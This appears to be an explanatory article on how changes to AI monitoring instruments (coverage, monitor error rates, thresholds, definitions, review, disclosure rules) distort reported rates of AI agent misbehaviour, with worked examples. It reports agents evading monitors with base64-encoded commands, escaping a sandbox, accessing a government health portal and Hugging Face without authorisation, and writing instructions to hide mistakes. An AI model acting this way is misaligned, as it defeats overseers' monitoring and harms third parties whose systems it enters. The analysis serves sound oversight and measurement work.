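# Comparing metrics of AI system behaviour when the monitoring instrument changes

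## What a monitored metric records and how the instrument enters it

Developers, outside evaluators and regulators use metrics to track how AI systems behave over time. Examples are the share of an agent's sessions that contain an unauthorised action and the number of incidents that companies report in a quarter. The monitoring instrument is everything used to turn behaviour into such a number: what the operator observes, the monitor or judge that labels it, the monitor's or judge's prompt and threshold, the test tasks, the definitions and the counting rules. Operators often replace parts of this instrument. Each replacement can change the number even if the behaviour is the same, or mask a real change in behaviour by keeping the number steady.

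In this example, whose figures are invented, a company runs a coding agent, a language-model program that writes and executes software for a user. The company wants to know how often the agent does something nobody authorised, such as deleting a database the user never mentioned, so a second language model reads every session and flags or passes it. In month 1, the agent takes an unauthorised action in 0.5% of sessions, but nobody at the company knows this true rate. The monitor flags 60% of those sessions (its sensitivity is 0.60) and passes 99.8% of the harmless ones (its specificity is 0.998). Its flag rate, the share of monitored sessions that it flags, is therefore 0.50%.

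In month 2 the company ships a new agent and a new monitor in the same release. The true rate drops to 0.4%. The new monitor, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.996, flags 0.76% of sessions. The company's dashboard shows unauthorised actions up by half, although the agent now commits a fifth fewer of them.

### The flag-rate equation

Counting the sessions shows where the extra flags come from.

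| Per 100,000 sessions | Month 1 | Month 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases | 500 | 400 |
| Real cases flagged | 300 | 360 |
| Real cases missed | 200 | 40 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 199 | 398 |
| All flags | 499 | 758 |

A session can earn a flag in two ways. Either the agent misbehaved and the monitor caught it, which happens in a share of sessions equal to the true rate times the sensitivity, or the agent did nothing wrong and the monitor flagged it anyway, which happens in a share equal to one minus the true rate, times one minus the specificity. No session can do both, so the shares add:

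flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for an LLM judge, a language model that scores or labels another system's outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it as the classical misclassification relationship, and it is indeed much older than language models. Rearranging it makes the monitor's part easier to see:

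flag rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first term is the share of sessions the monitor would flag even if the agent behaved perfectly, which is 0.2% in month 1 and 0.4% in month 2. The bracketed term is the slope, or how much the flagged share rises per unit increase in the true rate. It is 0.598 in month 1 and 0.896 in month 2. For the new monitor to reproduce the old reading of 0.50%, the true rate would have had to fall to 0.11%.

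The month 1 flag rate of 0.50% matches the true rate of 0.5% only because 200 misses happen to offset 199 false alarms, so the match does not show that the monitor is well calibrated. Lee and colleagues give the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel as (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of (1 − specificity) and (1 − sensitivity). The raw rate overstates true rates below this point and understates those above it. The point is almost exactly 0.5% for the month 1 monitor. It is 3.8% for the month 2 monitor, which is better at catching real cases but therefore overstates a true rate of 0.4%.

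Specificity matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. It changed by only two tenths of a percentage point between the months, yet 199 of the 259 extra flags are false alarms. Rates are easier to compare when the behaviour is common and one judge scores everything. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used a judge that raised at most 3 false positives in 200 trials but missed many real cases. Its headline prevalence of 10.91% is only a lower bound, but the models can still be compared by dividing one rate by another, because the same sensitivity multiplies every model's rate and roughly cancels. Sensitivity no longer cancels when the judge changes. Even with perfect specificity in both months, the coding agent's flag rate would have risen by a fifth, from 0.30% to 0.36%, while the real rate fell by a fifth.

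Low readings are equally suspect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an LLM judge evaluating production agents in multi-turn transactions caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. Such a judge can return a failure rate near zero under almost any true rate, so without independent human labels, a near-zero reading doesn't set an upper bound on how often the agents fail.

### The chain from behaviour to published number

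A monitored metric depends not only on the monitor's sensitivity and specificity but also on how often the agent has an opportunity to misbehave, which is determined before any monitor runs. An agent can misuse production credentials only in a session that gives it some. Suppose it does so in one of every 40 such sessions, and that a fifth of month 1's sessions carry credentials. The true rate is then 0.5%. If customers tighten their settings and the share drops to 16%, the true rate falls to 0.4% even though the agent is just as likely to misuse credentials when it has them. Even the real improvement in the example may therefore have nothing to do with the new agent.

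Coverage is the share of all sessions that the monitor checks. Widening it can raise but not lower the number of flags, and it changes the flag rate only if the newly covered sessions differ from the old ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor with partial coverage, a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may run a command without asking the user. File reads and edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier, and neither do commands that a user's own narrow rules already permit. Anthropic suspends users' broadest rules in auto mode because they would hide from the classifier "the commands most capable of causing damage". If those rules stayed in force, every user who added one would lower the number of blocked actions without changing what the agent attempted.

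Sensitivity and specificity affect the metric at the detection step, and both depend on the agent as well as the monitor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that applying a judge's error rates measured on one model to another assumes judge invariance. A new agent that spreads a deletion over several scripts could break that assumption even if the monitor doesn't change. The figures for Anthropic's two-stage classifier show how much a change of detector can move a metric. The fast first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones; with the slower second stage added, the figures are 0.4% and 17%. If 0.4% of actions were truly dangerous, the first stage would flag 8.8% of all actions and the full pipeline 0.73%, a twelvefold difference for the same behaviour. The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 real cases, of which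 about nine were missed, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

Many monitors give a score, and an operator has to choose the threshold at which it becomes a flag. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 language models rated the severity of coding sessions from 1 to 10. In one session the agent, asked only to fix a bug and write tests, ran a full production pipeline. Apollo's reference severity was 8, though that reference also came from a pipeline of language models. Of the seven monitors whose scores Apollo lists for the session, one gave it a 2, two a 5, one a 6 and three a 7. Three of these monitors would flag the session at a threshold of 7, and six would at a threshold of 5. Lowering the threshold raises the flag rate because the monitor catches more real problems (higher sensitivity) and also flags more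 harmless sessions (lower specificity).

Human review comes next. If reviewers in the example read every flag and strike the false alarms without error, the published rate becomes 0.30% in month 1 and 0.36% in month 2. Review removes false alarms but cannot restore missed cases, so the trend still points the wrong way. Review can also change a number drastically. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested coding agents against a file of written rules, reports that a blind human pass struck all 31 of the automatic checker's raw findings. Reviewers also tire. In a study of 1,053 paid testers described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

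What counts as a case depends on the definition. *ADR* (2026), an account of a security monitor for AI agents inside companies, reports analysts' verdicts on the monitor's alerts: 34% true, 17% true but non-malicious, and 49% false. The non-malicious alerts came mainly from the companies' own security testers, and the confirmed share is 34% or 51% depending on whether they are included. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (the document that accompanies the model's release), OpenAI merged its "harassment" test category into "hate" and renamed "violence" to "gore". The renaming left the underlying test unchanged, but the merger means that the new hate score and those in older cards come from different tests.

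Finally, the metric depends on its denominator. If sessions in the example grew from an average of 40 agent actions to 80, flagged sessions per million actions would fall from 125 to 95, and the company could truthfully report a decline. The unit matters just as much for a single figure. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contain a blocked action, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 checked actions, none of them dangerous, would still have about a 10% chance of containing a block. This assumes that errors are independent and that the earlier error rate holds for Gusto's traffic.

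One published comparison depends on nearly all of these links. Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of sessions where the classifier decided. The comparison covered only sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model then graded these sessions again, and "serious" meant 7 or more on a ten-point scale. The same grader scored both groups over the same two months, so this comparison is far better than one across a change of monitor. But because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, the gap between them will widen or narrow without any difference in harm if the safety pipeline flags more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

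### Reliability, validity and proxy outcomes

An instrument is reliable if it gives the same reading when it measures the same thing again, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The month 1 monitor could be perfectly reliable, flagging the same 499 sessions on every rerun, and still be wrong about 199 of them each time. Apollo Research found the same problem with its graders. Averaging repeated scores from one model "cancels noise but not its bias", while averaging scores from different models worked better because their biases partly offset each other.

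A judge can be consistent with itself and still disagree with people, so an evaluator has to test the two properties separately. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) did so for 11 LLM judges of safety. Apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preference between two sources by up to 98%. If a new agent apologises more but otherwise acts the same, its safety score could therefore change, and rerunning the judge would not reveal that the wording was the cause.

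A metric is most likely to lose validity when it is a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity that stands in for a behaviour nobody observes directly. For example, one could use the share of permission prompts that users approve as a proxy for how many of an agent's proposed commands are harmless. Anthropic reported that share as 93% in its first account of the classifier and 97% in its August 2026 post. It does not say how it counted either figure, so the rise could come from better agents, less careful users or a different mix of prompts. The controlled study suggests that the proxy is poor in any case, since the testers approved a plainly dangerous command 86% of the time.

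### A changed instrument as a rival explanation

This problem predates AI. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), a survey written for education researchers, uses the simple before-and-after study as its "bad example". In such a study, researchers measure a group, apply a treatment, measure the group again and credit the treatment with the difference. The survey lists eight classes of outside influence that could produce the difference instead. One is instrumentation, a change in the calibration of the measuring device or in the observers or scorers. For example, a spring scale stretches, an essay grader's standards drift, or a classroom observer becomes more skilful or more bored. To control for this with essays, the survey suggests shuffling the old and new ones together and having someone grade them without knowing which came first. *Instrumentation*,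 a teaching page from Athabasca University, describes almost exactly the coding-agent case, in which a recording device becomes better at detecting the target behaviour between the two measurements.

The objection applies to any before-and-after difference because, in the flag-rate equation, each reading depends on the monitor's sensitivity and specificity as well as the true rate. If sensitivity and specificity stay fixed and the monitor is better than chance (the two sum to more than 1), the flag rate can rise only when the true rate rises. If they can change, the true rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same when the flag rate rises.

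Policy and measurement also tend to change together. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, wrote of the "new broom" that reforms record keeping along with everything else. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty larceny jumped, as he had predicted, because officers began to record complaints they had previously left out. Reported killings, which are harder to omit, barely changed. When an AI company releases a new model and a new monitor together, a change in the metric could likewise come from either one.

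A significance test does not protect against this error. Campbell counts instability, the ordinary fluctuation in any series, as the only threat to which such tests are relevant. With 100,000 sessions a month, the rise from 499 flags to 758 is about seven standard errors, so it is certainly not due to chance, but it does not reflect a rise in unauthorised actions.

Campbell was equally firm that critics must offer a plausible rival explanation, not merely a possible one. For a monitored metric, a plausible rival must be large enough to account for the observed change. If the month 1 monitor's sensitivity had risen from 0.60 to 0.62, the flag rate would have gone from 0.50% to 0.51%, which would not explain a 50% relative increase.

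### Questions to ask of a moved metric

The order below puts first what documents can settle, and leaves for later what needs human labels or fresh runs.

1. What is the number a count of, and over what? Ask for the raw flags and the raw sessions in both periods, and check that the unit and the definition of a case are the same.
2. Which parts of the instrument changed, and on what dates? The list should cover the monitor's version, prompt and threshold as well as the rules for human review. An operator who cannot supply it has not ruled out a changed instrument.
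3. Did the agent have the same opportunities to misbehave, and did the monitor see the same kinds of session?
4. Is the movement larger than the series' usual wobble? If it is not, there may be nothing to explain.
5. How often is each monitor wrong on the agent it watched? *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people adjudicate flagged cases to estimate false alarms and review a sample of unflagged ones to estimate misses. The second task is expensive when behaviour is rare: in month 2 only one unflagged session in about 2,500 hides a real case, and a random sample of 1,000 would turn up none two times out of three. The error rates are what one needs to estimate the true rate from the flags.
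6. How much of the movement is left when one instrument reads both periods? Only this separates the agent's share of the change from the monitor's.
7. Does a flag still stand for the harm that prompted the monitoring? *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that monitoring can itself alter the behaviour it measures, in which case the flag rate may have moved because the agent now does the same damage in a form that the monitor does not recognise.

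## How wider or sharper monitoring raises the count without a change in behaviour

An operator who monitors an agent more closely usually finds more misbehaviour, whether or not the agent is misbehaving more. A detection-driven artefact is an apparent change in behaviour caused by monitoring more activity, monitoring different activity or using a more sensitive monitor. Some changes in monitoring affect only the count of cases and others also affect the rate, but each leaves evidence that an outsider can ask to see.

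| What the operator changes | Count of cases | Rate per monitored session | Trace in the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers more sessions of the same kind | Rises in proportion | Stays the same | Sessions covered all along show no change |
| Covers sessions of a different kind | Rises | Moves towards the rate of the new sessions | The whole change sits in the new sessions |
| Lowers the flagging threshold | Rises | Rises | The extra cases score between the new threshold and the old one |
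| Broadens the definition | Rises | Rises | The extra cases are milder or fall in new categories |
| Has people review more of the flags | Confirmed cases rise | Flag rate stays the same, confirmed rate rises | The backlog of unread flags shrinks |
| Searches old logs | Rises | Rises for past periods, if the operator revises them | Many cases date from before the search |
| Makes reporting easier or safer | Reported incidents rise | Flag rate stays the same | More minor cases, and shorter gaps between discovery and report |

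### Coverage

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a month, the agent misbehaves in 0.5% of them, and the monitor makes no mistakes. The monitor detects 200 cases a month when it covers 40% of sessions and 500 when it covers all of them. Detections rise 2.5-fold although the agent's behaviour has not changed. The flag rate stays at 0.5% because the number of monitored sessions also rises 2.5-fold. An imperfect monitor gives the same multiple if its error rates are the same in the new sessions, because false alarms also rise 2.5-fold.

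Now suppose that the agent misbehaves in 1.0% of the newly covered sessions. The monitor then finds 200 cases in the old 40,000 and 600 in the new 60,000. The count goes from 200 to 800 and the rate from 0.5% to 0.8%. The true rate across the whole company was 0.8% all along, and the old figure was right only for the part that the monitor could see. At full coverage the new rate is a weighted average:

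new rate = old coverage × rate in old sessions + (1 − old coverage) × rate in new sessions

The count and the rate can move in opposite directions. If the true rate in the newly covered sessions is 0.2%, the monitor finds 320 cases instead of 200, but the overall rate falls from 0.5% to 0.32%. A company could truthfully report either a 60% rise in cases or a 36% fall in the rate.

In all these cases, the remedy is to report a separate figure for the sessions that the monitor covered all along. This is easy if the logs record which sessions the old monitor saw. Otherwise, the operator has to reconstruct the old coverage from whatever determined it, such as the product, the team or the type of account.

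### Thresholds, definitions and review

A lower threshold adds cases that scored just below the old one, as with Apollo Research's example session. An operator can undo the effect by counting only sessions that scored at or above the old threshold, but only if they stored the raw scores and not just the flags.

A fixed threshold can also become easier to reach if the monitor starts to look for more things. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives an extreme example from the screening of people. A system tracks 1,000 attributes, an innocent person matches each one with a probability of 0.5%, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person has 5 matches on average and reaches 15 with a probability of about 0.023%, which produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million. If the system tracked 2,000 attributes and kept the threshold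 at 15, the same calculation would give a probability of about 8%, or more than 80,000 false alerts.

Pollanen's calculation assumes independent matches and a rule that counts them, so its numbers don't apply directly to a language model that reads a whole transcript. False flags still add up, though more mildly, when several monitors read the same session and any one of them can raise a flag. Three monitors that each wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless sessions will together flag up to 0.6%.

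Definitions matter as much as thresholds, as an Australian example from 2026 shows. In June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. Officials also looked into three other public websites. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister said the agent's dealings with those three appeared to be "entirely normal". But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents the government later tabled in parliament, reports that before turning to Medicare the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three,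 the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The same events therefore count as one case if a case means successful unauthorised access, two if attempts are included, and four if every government site under investigation is included.

Adding human reviewers raises a published count if the existing reviewers could not read every flag. Suppose a monitor flags 499 sessions a month, of which 300 are real cases. If reviewers have time to read only a random 100 flags, they confirm about 60 cases. If the company hires enough people to read them all, they confirm 300, five times as many. A sign that added review caused the rise is that reviewers still confirm about 60% of the flags they read. If they had been reading the most alarming flags first, that share would fall and the average case would become milder as they read more flags.

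### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's March 2026 account of its internal coding agents is useful because it gives a figure for monitoring coverage, 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitoring model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agents saw and did, including their written reasoning, and the system passed the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. It flagged agents that encoded commands in base64 (a format people can't read at a glance) to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, or tried to slip instructions to their users. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage or scheming.

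The monitor also caught every case that employees had reported on their own, plus others they had not. An incident count would therefore have jumped when its source changed from employee reports to the monitor's flags. Employees can only report what they notice, so this comparison does not show how many cases both they and the monitor missed.

When monitoring already covers 99.9% of traffic, extending it to the rest can add little to the count. If the agent misbehaved in 0.5% of monitored sessions, full coverage would raise the count by only a fifth, even if every unmonitored session contained a case. OpenAI said the gap came mainly from bespoke or local setups, so the unmonitored sessions may well differ from the rest, but they are too few to change the total much.

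But the 99.9% figure referred to coding traffic. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was taking part in an internal capability evaluation, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. In July, OpenAI agents in another evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses safeguard coverage in internal evaluations as part of its explanation of that attack. A company can monitor nearly all of one kind of use and still have large gaps elsewhere, so a coverage figure is of little use unless readers know what it is a percentage of.

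By October 2026, OpenAI had extended the programme to all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations of its frontier models, along with internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The detector had also changed. Probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models then read its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented monitoring as one of several safeguards that run from training to public deployment.

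Anyone who plotted OpenAI's flagged cases from March to October would therefore be combining two populations and two detectors. The newly covered runs could easily have a higher true rate. The Medicare agent, for instance, was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. A higher rate in those runs would reproduce the second coverage example, in which the rate rises from 0.5% to 0.8% although no agent has changed. OpenAI also switched off live internet access during training, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. This removes the opportunity for unauthorised uploads and might instead lower the count without improving any model's behaviour.

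Detection also became faster, which can itself cause a temporary spike. Suppose that five cases occur every month and the operator discovers each one two months later. If a new system finds cases immediately and clears the backlog at the same time, the operator discovers 15 cases in the month of the change and five a month after that. On a chart by date of discovery, misbehaviour seems to triple for a month and then return to its previous level.

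OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that the change of monitor matters for incidents of that kind. But this is only one incident, and OpenAI knew about it when building the system, so the test is little help in estimating how much the extension would raise the count in general.

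### The 2026 disclosures by date

Several AI companies' agents accessed real computer systems without permission in 2026, and most of the news about it came out within a few months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported one batch on 16 September. The Medicare case became public on 24 September. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report on the Medicare case, also mentions an earlier case in which Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The table lists cases with usable dates. The last case involved no outside system but belongs to the September batch.

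| Case (2026) | Occurrence | Discovery | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google: Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Unclear | By late September |
| OpenAI: model uses an access key that someone had left exposed online | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September |
| OpenAI: agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 24 September |
| OpenAI: agents attack Hugging Face | July | July | July |
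| OpenAI: unreleased model writes stray instructions into its own work summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September |

Of the four OpenAI cases, one was disclosed in July, none in August and three in September, which looks like an escalation. However, one occurred in May, one in June and two in July, with none after that. Neither series is long enough to show a trend, but a reader who saw only the disclosure dates would get a very different impression from one who saw only the dates of occurrence.

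The low counts for August and September in the series by occurrence are also partly an artefact of delayed discovery. OpenAI took 10 days to discover the misuse of the key, 22 to discover the stray instructions and 54 to discover the Medicare breach, so any count for the most recent two months is likely to grow. The September count has already grown, because Business Today describes a further case from that month, in which a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged that case within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

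Closer searching clearly explains the appearance of only one case in the September cluster, the Medicare breach. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a retrospective review of misaligned activity, which according to Information Age covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, Australian time, and OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government's own systems had not detected it, so without the search it might never have entered any count. The search explains why and when people learned of the breach, but not why it happened.

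The evidence is weaker for the other cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for at least three of the six incidents in the batch. A search would produce this cluster, but so would one employee noticing several related problems on the same day. The Google case has no clear discovery date, and we can't attribute it to better detection or worse behaviour without knowing who found it and how.

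OpenAI also became more willing to report incidents at the same time. Financial Express notes that it used to collect several incidents before publishing, and now publishes even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that any employee can now flag a suspected incident. OpenAI aims to disclose incidents that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex cases can take longer. These rules should produce more reported incidents per month, and more minor ones, even from identical models. They should also shorten delays. OpenAI published the misused key incident 124 days after it occurred, and the stray instructions incident 60 days after.

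The Financial Express headline refers to six failures "in 6 months", but according to Asianet Newsable, the earliest incident occurred in October, about eleven months before publication. Six months is the period in which OpenAI recorded the incidents, so dividing six incidents by six months would not give a meaningful monthly rate. According to Mediafax, OpenAI cautions that the reports are individual cases and do not measure how often its models behave this way.

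One item in the batch has a denominator. OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or other misconduct in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra. This eightfold difference is much more informative than the number of disclosures, because opening more files would not by itself change it. It would be strong evidence of an improvement if OpenAI had used the same detector, at the same threshold, on both sets of summaries and the two training runs had involved similar tasks.

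### Public incident databases

Outside the companies, most counts of AI incidents come from databases that collect news reports, and an operator's monitoring is then only one of many things that affect the number. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three factors that a raw count mixes together. One is how likely people are to notice and report an incident, another is exposure (the opportunity for harm to occur), and the third is how often harm follows from each unit of exposure. As a formula:

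recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

The method starts with a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods and compares their growth. If exposure and harm per exposure both rise, the trend is "escalating". If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, it is "mitigating". If exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when harm per exposure also falls. If the data are too poor, the analyst labels the question unclassifiable.

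In the main example, the exposure is a conversation in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and the harm is a response that encourages it or fails to discourage it. The measured change from 2024 to 2025 differs greatly depending on the counting method.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
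| Individual cases among them, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

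(The paper prints the last calculation as 3/1.7, which is upside down, but 0.55 is the right result.)

Most of the OECD monitor's near-tenfold rise consists of repeated coverage and of articles about chatbots in general. The AI Incident Database has a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many people each entry covered, and the total went from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that described large groups. One of them was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a company's decision to publish a statistic increased the apparent harm by four to five orders of magnitude.

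The table's estimates show harm rising more slowly than exposure, so the authors classify the trend as mitigating. The formula also gives a rough idea of how much recording changed. If harmful conversations grew 1.7-fold while matching entries in the AI Incident Database grew sixfold, entries per harmful conversation grew about 3.6-fold. This is only illustrative, since news reports mostly concern physical injury and lawsuits, which involve a tiny and unusual part of those conversations.

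The "mitigating" label is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues took the weekly share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, 0.15%, from one OpenAI publication of October 2025 and applied it to both years and to every chatbot. The improvement comes from OpenAI's rates of undesired responses, which the researchers simplified to 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. OpenAI measured these rates on deliberately challenging conversations, so the estimated fall in harm per exposure depends on one company's test and on the assumption that its competitors improved equally. With rough allowances for error, the researchers' model gives probabilities of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

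They argue that trends are safer than levels because stable biases cancel when one period's figure is divided by another's. That is correct, but only if the way of measuring stays fixed, and a new monitor or reporting rule changes it. The method also works poorly for deliberate harm. They found cyberattacks and deepfake scams unclassifiable, and attackers do not report their attempts.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an overall ratio of incidents to use. Their incident index combines database entries, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and moderation actions. The incident index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their usage index grew about 350% a year, so the ratio fell by more than 80% over the period.

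Trout and colleagues acknowledge that a company that spends more on detection finds more violations, and that companies may change their detection and reporting criteria over time. The company disclosures also mix harms that happened with harms that the company prevented, so better prevention can look like more incidents. A policy change can also badly distort such a series. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared chats discoverable and removed the links in bulk. These removals made up over 80% of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, and Trout and colleagues excluded them.

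From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation activity grew 5.1-fold and the number of ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation activity per message fell only slightly. This could mean that harm per message hardly changed, or that it fell while OpenAI found a larger share of it. The two series alone are not enough to tell which.

Trout and colleagues also recalculated the overall ratio with one or two of the data series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception kept only company disclosures on the incident side and rose sharply, partly because those series lack data for 2023. The agreement among the other 44 does not rule out a bias shared across the series, because such a bias would remain when one or two are left out. News databases record more incidents when AI attracts attention and fewer when incidents become too routine to report, and Trout and colleagues suspect that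 the second effect is much larger. If so, part of the decline in their ratio reflects a decline in reporting, but three annual data points are too few to show how large that part is.

### Real rises dismissed as better detection

Increased monitoring is a convenient explanation for a company whose numbers are getting worse, even when the real cause is a change in behaviour. In the second coverage example, the count rose from 200 to 800 and the rate from 0.5% to 0.8% because the new sessions were different. Suppose instead that all sessions were alike and that the agent became worse in the month when coverage expanded, raising the true rate from 0.5% to 0.8% everywhere. The company would again see 800 cases and a rate of 0.8%. It can distinguish the two explanations by checking the 40,000 sessions that the monitor covered all along. These contain 200 cases if only the coverage changed and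 320 if the agent became worse, a difference far too large to be chance.

Wider coverage and better detection can raise the count only by a limited factor. Going from 40% to full coverage multiplies detections by at most 2.5 if the newly monitored sessions are like the others. If the old monitor caught 60% of the real cases in the sessions it covered, a better one can catch at most 1.67 times as many. Together, these changes can raise confirmed cases to about four times the old count, and any larger rise needs another explanation. This limit depends on a sound estimate of how many cases the old monitor missed. It applies only after reviewers have removed false alarms, which have no comparable limit.

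If the new monitor finds few extra cases in last year's logs, better detection does not explain this year's rise. Severity is another clue, because serious cases are harder to miss. The number of killings recorded in Chicago, for example, barely changed when the police reformed their records. Severity is a less reliable clue for AI agents, since a breach of a government portal went unnoticed for almost two months.

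Agents can also become harder to catch, and the flag rate then understates how much their behaviour has worsened. OpenAI's monitor detected agents disguising commands to evade it, and nobody knows how many such attempts succeeded. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI attributed its 2026 incidents not to detection alone but to weak security controls and models that advanced faster than it had expected.

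Even a correct adjustment can mislead a reader who wants to know how many people are affected. In the self-harm example, the harmful share of conversations fell by almost half, but by the same estimates there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

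## Correcting a flag rate for the monitor's errors

An operator who knows how often a monitor errs can calculate the true rate from the flag rate. The calculation is simple, but when the behaviour is rare, the result is accurate only if the operator knows the monitor's specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The derivation starts from the flag-rate equation in its rearranged form:

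flag rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the coding agent, it gives 0.00299 / 0.598, or 0.5%, in the first month and 0.00358 / 0.896, or 0.4%, in the second. Although the flag rate rose by half, the corrected rate fell by a fifth, which matches the real change.

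This works because the error rates in the example are exact. In practice the company would have to estimate them, and a small error in the new monitor's specificity changes the conclusion.

| Specificity assumed for month 2 | Estimated true rate | Change from month 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.995 | 0.29% | −42% |
| 0.996 (correct) | 0.40% | −20% |
| 0.997 | 0.51% | +2% |
| 0.998 (the old monitor's) | 0.62% | +24% |

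An error of 0.001 in specificity changes the estimate by about 100 sessions in 100,000, which is as large as the whole improvement from 500 cases to 400. An error in sensitivity matters less here. If the company assumed a sensitivity of 0.80 instead of 0.90, it would estimate a rate of 0.45% and still see a fall.

Using the wrong monitor's error rates can be worse than making no correction. If the company applied both of the old monitor's error rates to the new monitor's flags, it would get 0.93%, which is further from the true rate than the raw 0.76%. The formula even gives a negative rate for month 2 if the assumed specificity is below about 0.992.

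### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Lee and colleagues turn the formula into a full procedure for LLM judges. People label a calibration set, the judge labels the same items, and a comparison of the two gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator puts these into the formula and calculates a confidence interval that allows for chance in the calibration set as well as in the main data. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

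variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

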